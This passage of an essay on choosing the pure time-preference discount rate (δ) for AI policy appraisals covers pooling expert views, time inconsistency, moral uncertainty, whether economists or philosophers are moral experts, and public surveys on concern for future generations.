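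Someone who believes that moral questions have true answers could still treat each expert's answer as an imperfect measurement of the truth. But experts who learned the same arguments may make the same mistakes, so a hundred answers might contain little more information than a few.

The objection is stronger for the overall discount rate, because most economists base it on both market returns and justice. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, economists who relied entirely on market returns recommended a rate about two percentage points higher than those who relied entirely on justice. A recommended rate is therefore partly a forecast, and officials who apply gamma discounting to such rates will exaggerate the moral disagreement. They would do better to pool estimates of growth as forecasts and use an ethical pooling rule only for δ.

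### A panel that revises its own plan

Suppose a government can release a powerful AI service in 2076, producing 100 units of welfare, or wait until 2096, when a safer version will produce 115. For simplicity, all the welfare arrives in the year of release. In 2026 the panel averages its factors and values the early release at 100 × 0.724 = 72 and the later one at 115 × 0.690 = 79, so it recommends waiting.

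Fifty years later, a new panel with the same 65:35 split repeats the exercise. Releasing now is worth 100, and waiting is worth 115 × 0.838 = 96. The new panel therefore recommends immediate release, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their moral views.

Economists call this time inconsistency. Each expert alone would be consistent, since the 65 would always wait and the 35 would always release early. The reversal happens because the averaged factor falls more slowly between distant years than between near ones. In 2026, the panel discounts the years between 2076 and 2096 by about 0.24% a year, but in 2076 it discounts the same years by 0.89% a year. A panel that uses one constant rate, such as its mean or median, avoids this problem.

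Millner and Heal show that a panel can average factors and keep to its plan if it changes the experts' shares over time. Each expert's influence has to shrink at that expert's own δ. The 35 experts, who prefer welfare to come early, would start with 35% of the influence but have about 10% in 2076 and 2% in 2126.

This may suit a fixed group planning for itself, but a government in 2076 would have little reason to give 10% of the influence to a view that 35% of its experts still held. Millner and Heal accept some inconsistency between generations because they think it is too much to expect people centuries apart to agree. For small projects, they see no practical difficulty in recalculating the rate each time.

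Larger decisions are harder because each government has to anticipate what later ones will do. In the example, a 2026 appraisal that counts on the benefits of waiting until 2096 is unrealistic if officials can predict that their successors will release the service early.

### Votes, future generations and open minds

Experts could vote instead of averaging their views. Millner and Heal describe a series of committees, each of which decides only how much society consumes in its own period. If all members have an η of 1, and every committee averages its members' views and expects its successors to do the same, the result is what a single planner would choose using the harmonic mean of their δs. The harmonic mean gives the most influence to low values. If the 65 experts who answered zero had said 0.1% instead, the harmonic mean would be about 0.15%.

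Every committee would prefer a different plan, but none can bind its successors. If each committee instead takes a majority vote on consumption in its own period, society follows the plan of the median member, and a majority always prefers this to the averaging committees' result. Each vote must cover only one period, because a vote on the entire future could have no winner, with plan A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But on the imaginary panel, the 65 win every vote, so the other 35 have no influence.

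In another approach, which Millner and Heal take from the economists Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke, a planner consults the experts of every generation and follows them whenever they all agree. The planner's δ is constant, and if the experts also disagree about how consumption produces welfare, it has to be lower than every expert's answer. The reason is that experts in 2126 will give full weight to welfare in 2126, and counting their concern as well as ours increases the weight on that year. The condition is demanding, because a single expert who answers zero rules out every positive δ.

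*Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (Millner, 2020) combines experts' views without a central planner or a vote. Experts keep their own views but admit that they may change their minds, so they give some weight now to the judgments they may hold later. Suppose the experts fall into two camps, and every year each expert has a 2.5% chance of adopting the view of a randomly chosen colleague, or about one change every forty years. Each expert's valuation of the future then includes a little of the other camp's valuation next year, which includes a little more from the year after, and so on. Over a long enough period, the views mix so much that both camps reduce the weight on welfare at the same yearly rate.

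On the imaginary panel, that rate is about 0.54% if the 65 experts' δ is just above zero. The weight those 65 experts put on welfare in 2126 falls from 1 to about 0.65, while the other camp's rises from 0.045 to about 0.26. This reduces the difference between the camps from a factor of 22 to a factor of 2.6. The remaining gap never closes, because the camps agree on how fast the weight falls but not on its level.

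Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting* applies an earlier version of the model to the real survey and assumes 2% growth. Even when experts give 90% of the weight to their own views, the range of their recommended discount rates shrinks by a factor of more than eight for horizons beyond fifty years.

Not everyone will accept the assumption about later judgments. An expert who is convinced that all generations count equally might regard a future change of mind as a mistake, yet in the model, the possibility of that change reduces her weight on welfare in 500 years from 1 to about 0.08. She can admit that she may be wrong without agreeing to defer to whatever she later believes.

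Millner and Heal conclude that long-run discount rates for benefits that are certain to arrive should be very low. In three of the methods they review (averaging discount factors, consulting every generation and nondogmatic discounting), δ, η or both end up at or below the lowest value any expert gives. In Millner's model, if consumption grows, η falls to the lowest expert's value, while δ generally settles at a mixture of everyone's views. Voting doesn't lead to the lowest δ either. The difference matters for AI policy because officials may leave out the wealth effect when they value lives saved, and the rate then depends only on δ. The case for a very low rate is therefore stronger for distant income than for distant lives.

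### Expert shares as probabilities

Philosophers treat the same problem as one facing a single decision-maker who is unsure what is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government that knows all the effects of a carbon tax but not how to weigh future people against present ones. The book's default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a moral theory gives for an option. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true) and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total.

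An official could use the panel's shares as credences, 65% for a δ of zero and 35% for 3.15%. If both views value a year of life today equally, a year of life in 2126 gets a weight of 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.045 = 0.67, the same as averaging the discount factors. But this assumes that a view held by 65% of the panel has a 65% chance of being right, and the organisers could have chosen a panel with different shares.

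The official also has to compare the two theories' scales. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Sophie, who gives extra weight to people close to her but begins to suspect that everyone counts equally. Her new view could mean that strangers matter as much as she thought her family did, or that her family matters only as much as she thought strangers did. Both versions treat people equally, but they imply different stakes when she compares them with her old view.

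The same choice arises for δ. If equality means raising the weight of people in 2126 to the weight the discounting theory gives us, the pooled weight is 0.67. If it means lowering our weight to the one that theory gives them, the pooled weight is 0.12, the same as averaging the numbers for later years. MacAskill and colleagues would look at why someone finds equality convincing. Ramsey blamed discounting on weakness of imagination. This suggests that we undervalue later people, which supports the higher figure. An expert who thinks the present generation overrates itself would support the lower one.

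In one of their calculations, Millner and Heal scale each expert's valuations so that a future with constant welfare has the same total value for every expert. An expert who sets δ at zero then gets no weight, because the unscaled total is infinite. On the imaginary panel, the 35 experts alone would decide, and welfare in 2126 would count for 0.045. If the other 65 said 0.1% instead of zero, it would count for about 0.09.

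When two theories assign amounts of value to the options but share no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues favour rescaling them so that their valuations have the same variance across the options. In a choice between two policies, the difference in value is then the same size under every theory, so the view with more credence wins, which for the imaginary panel is another form of majority rule.

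Another danger of a common scale is that a theory with very large stakes can dominate the decision even if almost nobody believes it. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should lie, but has a 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he takes the infinity literally, that 1% credence is enough to make lying the wrong choice.

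When experts' discount factors are averaged, one expert in a hundred who sets the discount rate on future welfare (δ) at zero has limited influence on the weight given to a single year, such as 2126. That expert can add at most 0.01 to the average factor. But the same expert can dominate the average for measures against extinction, which affect the whole future. On the total view, the whole future is worth about 32 years of present welfare at a δ of 3.15%. At a δ of zero, it is worth 100,000 years if other hazards have a 0.001% chance of ending humanity each year. If one expert in a hundred says zero and the rest say 3.15%, the one adds 1,000 years to the average, while the other 99 together add 31.

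MacAskill and colleagues refuse to solve this by giving such theories zero credence, because then no evidence could ever change the decision-maker's mind. They note that ordinary decision theory has the same difficulty with tiny chances of enormous benefits, for which nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. Until there is one, officials should be wary of any pooled value for preventing extinction that depends on a handful of experts.

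### Experts who give no number

The mean, the median and the averaged factor all leave out experts who don't answer. This amounts to assuming that they would have split the same way as those who did. In the economists' survey, 17 of the 197 respondents gave no δ. Another 27 people wrote to Drupp and colleagues to explain why they weren't taking part, and the most common reason was that they felt they lacked the expertise.

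If officials average the factors, they can at least calculate how much the missing answers could change the result, because an expert's factor normally lies between 0 and 1. If the 180 economists who gave a δ had answered like the imaginary panel, the weight on welfare in 2126 would be between 0.61 and 0.69, depending on what the other 17 thought. About half of the philosophers gave no δ, so the philosophers' weight could be between 0.32 and 0.84 if the five who discounted future welfare all used about 2.5%. An average of rates has no such upper limit, because a missing expert might have said 20%.

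These ranges make sense for people who lacked time or confidence. They don't represent someone who believes no such number should exist, but that person may still be able to rank policies. MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule for moral theories that only rank options. With three policies, the policy a theory ranks first gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none, and the decision-maker weights the points by their credence in that theory. A panel could score its experts' rankings the same way, without asking anyone for δ.

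The list of options can affect the winner, though. Suppose 55 experts prefer a testing rule to a licensing rule and 45 prefer licensing, so testing wins. Officials then add a slightly worse version of the licensing rule, which everyone ranks just below the original. Testing now gets 110 points (55 × 2), but the original licensing rule wins with 145 (55 × 1 + 45 × 2), even though nobody has changed how they rank the first two rules against each other.

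Some experts may reject even a ranking, because they think nobody can compare one person's loss with another's gain. Assigning a credence to this view can make it impossible to reach a decision. MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who gives it a credence of only 0.01% and is otherwise certain of utilitarianism. Under one natural extension of their rule, she could no longer conclude that saving a hundred lives is better than preventing a stranger's headache. They argue that this follows only if the two theories share a scale. Even if the theories share no scale, officials have no number to enter for the expert who holds this view, and can only record the objection beside the pooled result.

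## Whether domain experts have authority on ethical questions

Every pooling rule assumes that the experts' answers deserve some weight. Few people would object to that assumption for growth forecasts. But choosing δ requires a judgment about fairness, and an economist's judgment about fairness may deserve no more weight than a bus driver's.

In climate policy, specialists already influence how much weight future generations get. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that economists could ask the living population how it values later generations, but in practice researchers choose the discount rate themselves. In *Moral uncertainty over policy evaluation* (2018), the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo argued that specialists are the right people to choose it.

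### The case for domain experts

Some questions are moral but not quantitative, such as whether a government may lie to its citizens. Others are quantitative but not moral, such as how many cars will cross a bridge. Choosing δ is both a moral and a quantitative problem. According to Mintz-Woo, this combination makes domain experts better placed to solve it than moral philosophers or the public at large. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, gives the reasoning in more detail. It has roughly these steps:

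1. An appraisal needs exact values for δ and the elasticity (η), and observation alone can't supply them.
2. Choosing the values is a moral judgment, so it calls for some kind of moral expertise.
3. Moral theory can support only a few special values, such as δ = 0.
4. People who work with the parameters understand what happens when the values change, so they have better-informed intuitions about all the other values.
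5. Their intuitions should therefore count for more than other people's.

Some economists would reject the second step because they only want to copy people's existing preferences. Mintz-Woo replies that they need expert judgment too. A model uses a single constant, η, for everyone's attitude to extra consumption, although real attitudes surely vary with income, so somebody has to decide which constant is the best approximation. This is true, but it mainly shows a need for statistical judgment about which curve best fits people's behaviour, which is different from judging how much they ought to care about their great-grandchildren.

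Mintz-Woo also concedes that we can measure only the preferences of living people, but he denies that these preferences should all count equally, because some people are better informed than others. Elections, by contrast, give every voter an equal vote, however well informed they are. He therefore has to show that choosing δ is more like a technical task than like voting.

### Where moral argument runs out

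Mintz-Woo calls the special values that moral theory can support "critical values". Impartiality between generations supports δ = 0. Setting η = 0 means that only total consumption matters, and an infinite η means that only the worst-off matter. He sees no comparable argument for η = 2. He worries that philosophers favour the critical values because those are the ones their methods can support.

The philosophers whom Nesje and colleagues surveyed fit this description, since most of those who gave a δ answered zero. But they would also have answered zero if the argument for zero is correct, and Mintz-Woo does not claim that it is wrong. Economists also have a technical reason to prefer a small positive δ, whatever its moral merits, because their models stop producing useful results about an endless future when δ = 0.

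Besides picking out special values of δ, moral argument can rule out whole ranges. At a δ of 5%, one death today counts for more than 39 billion equally bad deaths 500 years from now, almost five times the present population of the world. Hardly anyone who understood this would accept it. At 1%, one death today counts for as much as 145 deaths in 500 years, which many people would still find too many. At 0.5% the number is 12, and at 0.6% it is 20. It is hard to imagine a principle that permits 12 and forbids 20, so Mintz-Woo is right that at some point theory can no longer decide between values.

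For many policies, moral arguments fail to settle the discount rate on future welfare (δ) only where the choice matters little. Welfare a century from now gets 61% of its full weight at a δ of 0.5% and 55% at 0.6%, a difference that would rarely reverse an appraisal. Raising δ from zero to 1% cuts the weight from 100% to 37%, and there are real moral arguments on both sides of that choice. Measures against extinction are an exception. On the total view, halving δ from 0.1% to 0.05% doubles the value of the future from 1,000 to 2,000 years of present welfare, yet no moral theory distinguishes between these two rates, and an economist's intuition probably doesn't either.

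Another of Mintz-Woo's arguments starts from a complaint by Partha Dasgupta, who accused Nicholas Stern and William Cline, another climate economist, of inconsistency for taking δ from moral philosophy but estimating η from consumers' behaviour. Mintz-Woo reasons that if philosophers should choose δ, they should also choose η. He finds it implausible that they should choose η, so he concludes that they shouldn't choose δ either. He adds that the two numbers are morally on a par, because raising one can offset lowering the other in the discount rate.

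A philosopher could respond by advising on both δ and η, since η includes a judgment about inequality, which philosophers have written a great deal about. When an AI policy saves lives and officials leave out the wealth effect, η can no longer offset δ.

### What a feel for the numbers is worth

The argument depends most on the step from understanding a parameter to having insight into its proper value. Mintz-Woo thinks that people who have never worked with the parameters have "little intuitive feel" for the differences between values. Philosophers told Nesje and colleagues that they felt unqualified to give numbers, which is some evidence for this.

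Knowing how a discount rate works doesn't settle what the rate should be. A pharmacist can tell a patient how much a higher dose of morphine will dull the pain and cloud the mind, but whether an hour without pain is worth an hour of confusion is for the patient to judge. Similarly, an economist can correctly calculate how much a higher discount rate, δ, cuts the weight on welfare in 2126 without establishing whether the resulting weight is fair.

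A domain expert's advantage is also easy to share. Once she publishes a table of weights, a philosopher or a citizen can read it, and a good questionnaire would include such a table.

Mintz-Woo could reply that someone who has run a climate model with fifty different values of δ has seen consequences that no table lists. He points out, for example, that people usually think about fairness as dividing a fixed quantity of goods. Over time the quantity isn't fixed, because goods that are invested instead of consumed produce more goods, and intuitions about dividing a fixed quantity don't account for this growth. An economist who works with investment every day is less likely to forget it.

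However, practice improves judgment most reliably when people find out whether they were right. A chess player who makes a bad move usually loses. An economist who raises δ sees the model's savings and temperatures change, so she gets a feel for the model, but she never finds out whether the new value was a moral mistake. If long practice also led to the right δ, we would expect experienced economists to give similar answers, but those Drupp and colleagues surveyed disagreed widely.

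The argument shows that an informed answer is better than an uninformed one, because a person who knows what 5% implies is less likely to accept those implications by accident. It gives no reason to prefer an informed economist to an informed philosopher, or to anyone else who understands the number.

### Recognising a moral expert

Lohmar (2021) argues in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* that philosophers are more reliable on moral questions than the average person. He begins with someone wondering whether to become a vegetarian. Before deciding, she collects facts, looks for biases in her own thinking and talks to people she respects, because she expects her later judgment to be better than her first reaction. Lohmar then imagines giving an ordinary person far more time to reflect, access to the published arguments, training to assess them, and colleagues who criticise her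 conclusions. Each addition should make her more reliable, and by the end she has everything that distinguishes a moral philosopher.

The argument is plausible, but it applies to anyone who has thought hard about a question. An economist who has spent thirty years on discounting has had time to think, a literature to draw on and colleagues to criticise the work, and lacks only training in moral theory. Lohmar also doesn't claim that philosophers are as reliable as engineers or doctors. They can't all be reliable on δ, because they gave Nesje and colleagues conflicting answers.

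To defer to moral experts, people need some way to identify them. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, describes experts as people whose testimony others ought to trust. A moral expert must therefore know considerably more about right and wrong than most people do, and others must have good reason to rely on her advice. She could have the knowledge without others having reason to trust her. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, cites earlier work by Cholbi and accepts that, even if one group held true moral beliefs more often, there would be no generally reliable way to identify that group. Outsiders have no test for δ comparable to checking whether an engineer's bridge stands.

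The philosopher David Enoch has suggested a way around this problem. In his example, a man supports each new war when it breaks out and regrets it a few weeks later. He notices that his colleague Alon tends to oppose these wars from the first day, for reasons the man later comes to share. When the next war begins, he has good reason to vote as Alon would, even though he still disagrees with him, because Alon has a track record on a moral question that the man's own later judgment confirms.

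The record does show, though, that Alon stays calm. He is good at predicting what his colleague will think once the excitement has passed, and the colleague remains the judge of whether Alon was right. Officials could try something similar for δ by asking people for a value before and after a months-long course, then checking which experts' initial values were closest to people's final ones. They would need to make sure those experts hadn't taught the course.

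Cholbi also disagrees with Mintz-Woo about what moral expertise is. He argues that it consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory, and that an expert's advice must be right because of what she knows, not by chance. On this view, an economist who arrives at the right δ by feel is right only by chance. But if moral theory supports only a few critical values, someone who knew the best theory might still be unable to choose between 0.5% and 0.6%. If Cholbi is right about expertise and Mintz-Woo is right about theory, there may be no full experts on δ.

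### Experts who need not be right

Mintz-Woo has since described a role for philosophers that doesn't require them to be right more often than other people. A strong moral expert knows the correct moral position and draws true conclusions from it, while a weak moral expert knows several positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. Philosophers train for the weaker role, and outsiders can check their work because it is easier to settle whether a conclusion follows from a premise than whether the premise is true.

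A weak expert could tell a minister who favours a δ of 0.5% that she is counting one death today as equal to twelve in 500 years. The minister would then decide whether she could accept that consequence. Mintz-Woo limits his argument to how individuals form moral beliefs, not how societies choose policies, but this kind of help seems just as useful in an appraisal.

However, understanding a moral problem is hard to separate from judging it. A philosopher who notices that one argument for discounting counts the risk of extinction twice will avoid that mistake when she sets her own δ. Other things being equal, people who understand a moral problem better should also judge it somewhat better. So it may be more useful to ask when philosophers judge well than whether they are moral experts. They may do well when the answer depends on a hidden assumption, but badly when it requires an intuitive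 sense of magnitude.

### From expertise to authority

Even if officials could identify an expert whose δ was more likely to be right than theirs, they might hesitate to adopt it on trust. In the puzzle Covaci (2019) describes, it seems fine to defer to a professor about physics, but not to a reliable moral expert about whether capital punishment is wrong. One explanation, which Mintz-Woo attributes to the philosopher Alison Hills, is that people don't deserve full moral credit for doing the right thing merely because someone told them to.

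Moral credit hardly matters in an appraisal, because the people of 2126 will care about the harm a minister's choice of δ prevented, whatever her motives. The need to justify that choice to the public is harder to dismiss. If she delays a medical AI system for the sake of later generations, some patients will lose by it and will ask why. If she cites only the panel's median of 0.5%, they will know who chose the weight but not why it is fair. She also needs the panel's reasons, and needs to understand them well enough to defend them.

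Knowing best is also different from having the right to decide. People follow some authorities, such as structural engineers, because those authorities know more than they do. They follow others because somebody has to settle the matter and there is an accepted way of appointing that person. A hospital ethics committee's authority is mostly of this second kind. Its members may know no more about right and wrong than the patients do, but they apply known rules within a legal framework, and people can usually appeal. Government ethics commissions have less power because they publish reasoned advice, often a compromise between their members, which ministers and legislators can reject.

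Much like a commission's, a panel's number for δ would have official force only once a finance ministry adopted it, and the ministry would be responsible for the result. This is compatible with Mintz-Woo's claim that experts' intuitions should weigh more heavily, since they can do so in advice that a minister may refuse. Even if economists understand δ best, that alone does not mean they should set it. The inference is tempting in appraisals because δ appears in a technical annex beside the growth forecast, where a minister can approve it without noticing that she has made a moral choice.

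### Whether training steadies moral judgment

Psychologists have found that irrelevant details distort ordinary people's moral intuitions. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes a common reply that philosophical training makes intuitions more reliable. On this view, laypeople's mistakes shouldn't count against philosophers, just as we don't doubt mathematicians because other people are bad at mathematics. Researchers have since tested philosophers' intuitions directly.

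Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave hypothetical moral cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups and varied the order of the cases. Some cases concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, and others concerned moral luck, such as whether a careless driver who kills a child is worse than an equally careless one who doesn't. The order shouldn't affect whether an act is wrong, but it changed people's answers by a similar amount in all three groups. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The effect on principles matters more for δ, because the case for setting it to zero rests on a general principle of impartiality.

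*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether framing affects philosophers' judgments. It adapted a problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. Most people choose the certain option, but when it is described as one in which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. Philosophers were no less prone to framing effects than academics from other fields. Making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to consider different versions of the scenario didn't reduce the effects.

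That result casts some doubt on Lohmar's assumption that reflection makes people more reliable, but doesn't refute it, because a pause in a questionnaire is very different from months of reading and criticism. Lohmar accepts that philosophers probably have biases, but doubts that they have special ones strong enough to cancel out the benefits of their training.

The results of a later and broader experiment were slightly more favourable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann's large online study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested expert moral philosophers and laypeople for five known biases. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Half the participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers "being saved", and the other half that it would result in the fisherman "being killed". They then rated how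 far they agreed that the man should make the noise.

Across the five scenarios, the wording significantly affected both groups. The effect was larger among laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. By the usual test, philosophers were biased in one scenario, a version of the disease problem, and laypeople in two, the disease problem and the shark. By a more lenient test, philosophers were biased in three and laypeople in four. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the philosophers' advantage in the shark scenario would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once, though they expect it to replicate. Overall, the two groups answered similarly, without the large gap found between chess masters and beginners.

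These experiments measured verdicts on cases. Mintz-Woo thinks that the biases affect such verdicts more than they affect the ability to check an argument, and he cites research in which studying philosophy predicted stronger reasoning skills. If he is right, philosophers are more reliable when they explain what a value of δ commits someone to than when they recommend one.

The results don't favour economists either. The academics from other fields were as easily swayed as the philosophers, and none of these experiments asked specialists about a number they use at work. An economist who has set δ at 0.5% for twenty years may well give the same answer however a survey words the question, but that consistency could as easily come from habit as from insight.

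Organisers can at least measure how much wording affects their own panel. They could tell a random half of the experts that a policy will save 1,000 people in 2126, and the other half that 1,000 people will die in 2126 without it. If the first half gave a median δ of 0.9% and the second 0.5%, the change in wording would have raised the weight on those people from 41% to 61%. The test needs a large panel, because with a dozen experts a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

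### What each kind of AI expert knows

In AI policy, "domain expert" could mean someone who knows about AI or someone who knows about discounting. Mintz-Woo means people who know, in theory and practice, what happens when the values of the parameters change. This describes economists who work on discounting, but not most machine-learning researchers or governance specialists. So if his argument succeeds, it supports asking those economists for the value of δ in an AI appraisal and gives AI experts no special standing.

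A simpler reason to doubt that knowledge of AI helps is that δ weights people's welfare by when they live, which doesn't depend on what harms them. If AI experts set δ at 0.1% while the rest of government used 0.5%, the welfare of someone living in 2126 would count for 90% of ours in the appraisal of an AI system and 61% in the appraisal of a reservoir.

Experts in different fields know different things that an appraisal needs. Suppose a government considers a rule that operators of power grids must be able to replace the AI systems that run them. The rule costs money now and would help if someone found a dangerous flaw in 2056. A machine-learning researcher can estimate how likely such a flaw is and how hard it would be to repair. A governance specialist can say whether regulators could enforce the rule and whether later governments would keep it. An economist can forecast growth and turn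 the costs and benefits into comparable sums. A philosopher can ask whether it is unjust to leave people with a danger they can't escape, which a sum of welfare might miss.

The first two of these are facts or forecasts, and so is most of the third. Experts in each profession can still let their own knowledge affect their choice of δ. The governance specialist may raise δ because she expects a later government to repeal the rule, and officials who also allow for repeal will then count that risk twice. A machine-learning researcher may raise δ because she distrusts forecasts about distant technology, although that doubt belongs in the probability of the flaw. An economist may raise it to match market returns. Mintz-Woo cites Joseph Heath's complaint that most philosophers treat a δ of zero as part of the framework and don't argue for it.

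For measures against extinction, however, Mintz-Woo's reasoning favours philosophers. The crucial question is whether it is a loss if people never come to exist, and the main answers (no loss or a full loss) are critical values of the kind that moral argument can reach. Experience with discounting models is little help because they mostly leave out population.

No single person is likely to know all of this. Mintz-Woo notes that practical moral judgments depend on facts from particular fields, and that few people have time to master many of them. A mixed panel is the obvious remedy, but what a philosopher should do on it depends on who else is there. *Explicit Methodologies for Normative Evaluation in Public Policy* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) begins with a philosopher joining a government committee of other academics, officials and representatives of civil society. Mintz-Woo thinks a lone philosopher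 may do best to act as a "conduit", who explains where the main moral theories agree and disagree about the policy. If several philosophers with different views take part, each can reasonably argue for their own. On an AI panel with one philosopher and eleven engineers, a philosopher who only reported δ = 0 would leave out most of what she could tell the others.

### Interests and shared commitments

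Cholbi illustrates a limit of expertise with the saying that a lawyer who represents herself has a fool for a client. The lawyer still knows the law, but she is too close to her own case to be treated as an expert on it. AI panels would include many people in her position. A researcher at an AI company may lose money if a rule delays the company's products, and would then have an interest in a high δ, which makes the rule's distant benefits look smaller. A governance specialist who works on long-term risks has the opposite interest, because a low δ makes the field look more important. Economists and philosophers may have published a particular value and be reluctant to abandon it. These interests don't show that anyone would answer dishonestly, but they are a reason to ask panelists for δ before telling them which policy it will affect.

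An expert's employer does not reliably indicate which way the expert may be biased. In some of Jones's models, a lower discount rate justifies accepting a greater risk of extinction. Someone who wants AI to advance quickly could therefore favour a low rate as sincerely as someone who wants it to stop.

Shared moral commitments are harder to detect than financial interests. Suppose ten panellists have no money at stake, but nine of them learned their ethics from the same few books and think that only total welfare matters. They may correct one another's arithmetic without anyone asking whether the present generation may give some priority to its own children. Their agreement would look like the result of careful discussion. Lohmar expects controversy with colleagues to counteract philosophers' tendency to seek support for what they already believe, but this requires colleagues who disagree,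 so the organisers would have to invite such people deliberately, including some who reject the idea of a δ altogether.

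## Setting the weight through the public and its representatives

If no profession has clear authority over δ, citizens could choose it themselves. A high δ spares people alive today some costs and leaves more of the harm to later generations. Democracies usually decide how to share burdens by voting, or leave the decision to politicians whom voters can remove, as they do with taxes and pensions. On this view, a finance ministry that takes δ from a panel of economists has let specialists decide a political question.

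Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, report that Kenneth Arrow defended a positive discount rate on democratic grounds, because people's own preferences typically include one. But the impatience people show is mostly about their own lives. Someone who borrows to pay for a holiday is trading her own future against her present, which doesn't show how much her great-grandchildren's welfare should count. The democratic argument therefore supports asking citizens for their judgment about later generations rather than inferring δ from how they borrow and save.

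### An interested party

The main objection is that people alive today gain from a high δ, while the future people who would lose from it have no vote. Barrett and Schmidt discuss two common principles for deciding who belongs in a democratic decision. One includes everyone the decision affects, and the other everyone it binds. Future people seem to qualify under both.

The political theorist Ludvig Beckman disagrees about the second principle, arguing that present governments can't rule over future people because future people can repeal our laws. That is a good reply for most regulation, since a parliament in 2076 can abolish an AI licensing rule from 2026. It fails when the decision can't be reversed, for example if an AI system has killed everyone or become impossible to remove from government.

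The objection also applies to every alternative, because economists, philosophers and ministers are alive today too. It favours experts only if they are less swayed by their own interests than other people. It does suggest that the public is more likely to set δ too high than too low. If voters knew that a low δ would raise their taxes and chose one anyway, their choice would be fairly strong evidence of what they think is fair.

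The Condorcet jury theorem, which Barrett and Schmidt discuss, also offers a mathematical argument for asking many people. Under the theorem, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter if each voter has a better than even chance of being right and voters make their mistakes independently. If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each voter's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. A common interest in a high δ could create such a bias. The theorem also assumes that there is a right value of δ, which not everyone accepts.

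### What people say when asked

In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked Americans how far ahead people and governments should look. They ran five studies with 3,876 participants from an online panel, and published their plans before collecting data. The title refers to a Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy principle that people should consider how their decisions will affect the seventh generation to come.

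Law and colleagues asked 593 people how many future 25-year generations the government should have in mind when it makes laws. Using a separate questionnaire, they classed about a sixth of the respondents as "impartial", meaning they expressed strong concern for people living 1,000 years from now and no less for people living a million years from now. The impartial group gave an average of 14 generations, or about 350 years, compared with 8.4, or about 210 years, for the others. In another sample, asked about collective decisions in general, the averages were 19 generations for the impartial group and 9 for the others.

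The averages probably overstate the typical answer. In the less impartial group, the standard deviation was 17 generations, twice the mean, so a few very large answers must have pulled the mean up. The question also began with the statement that most people share an obligation to protect the world for future generations, which encourages high answers. Respondents gave up nothing by naming a high number, and Law and colleagues acknowledge that people may express more concern than they would show if they had to pay for it.

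In the last study, participants rated their moral concern for the present generation and each of the next 50 from 0 (none) to 3 (highest). Among the less impartial participants, the average stayed at 1 or above for seven generations and was 0.92 for the eighth. Law and colleagues see this as a striking match with the Haudenosaunee principle. But 0.92 is hardly different from 1, so the match depends on their choice of 1 as the cutoff.

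Law and colleagues also tested whether an argument could change people's minds. Half the participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path where a child would later walk. These participants then read that it makes no difference whether the child cuts herself in a week or in a century, because "harm is harm, whenever it occurs". After reading some principles of longtermism, they wrote briefly about what they could do for later generations. The researchers report that concern extended 250 years ahead without this exercise and 1,000 years with it.

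That fourfold increase makes the change in people's attitudes sound larger than it was. On most measures, the exercise raised concern by a little over a third of a standard deviation, usually considered a small to moderate effect. If concern declines slowly with distance in time, a slight rise at every date can add centuries to the time before it falls below a threshold. The participants had also just read that future people matter equally, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts.

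Opinions about extinction also change with the framing. In an earlier survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The figure rose to 50% when people were asked to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The last prompt changes the facts of the case, so a different answer is reasonable. The rise from 23% to 50% is harder to interpret, but some people may not have thought about later generations until prompted.

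### From generations to a yearly rate

None of these answers is a value of δ. Someone who wants the government to consider eight generations might count them all equally, or count each half as much as the one before. Suppose she gives full weight to everyone for 210 years and none to anyone after that. For a benefit that stays the same every year forever, this gives the same total as a constant δ of just under 0.5%, the economists' median. But the weights differ at almost every date. Welfare a century from now gets full weight in her view and 61% with a δ of 0.5%, while welfare in 300 years gets no weight in her view and 22% with the same δ.

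Two of the supplementary studies by Law and colleagues come closer to measuring a weight, but they imply very different ones. In one, participants rated their obligation to later generations on a scale where 10 meant an obligation equal to that owed to the present generation. The average rating fell to half the present level after about 30 generations, or 750 years. A constant δ of about 0.09% would produce the same decline. In the other, participants divided 100 points of moral concern between the present generation and the next hundred. Strict impartiality would give the present generation about one point, but on average participants gave it more than half the points. A constant δ would have to be above 2.8% to produce that result. Welfare a century from now keeps 91% of its weight at the lower rate and about 6% at the higher.

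Both conversions are rough, because people may not have had a constant rate in mind. The gap is large mainly because one study let people express unlimited obligation, while the other had them divide a limited amount of concern among generations. An appraisal is more like the second study, since money spent on later generations isn't available for anything else. Even so, people in that study may have given the present generation extra points because they feel responsible for it in other ways, or because the form listed it separately and grouped later generations in fives.

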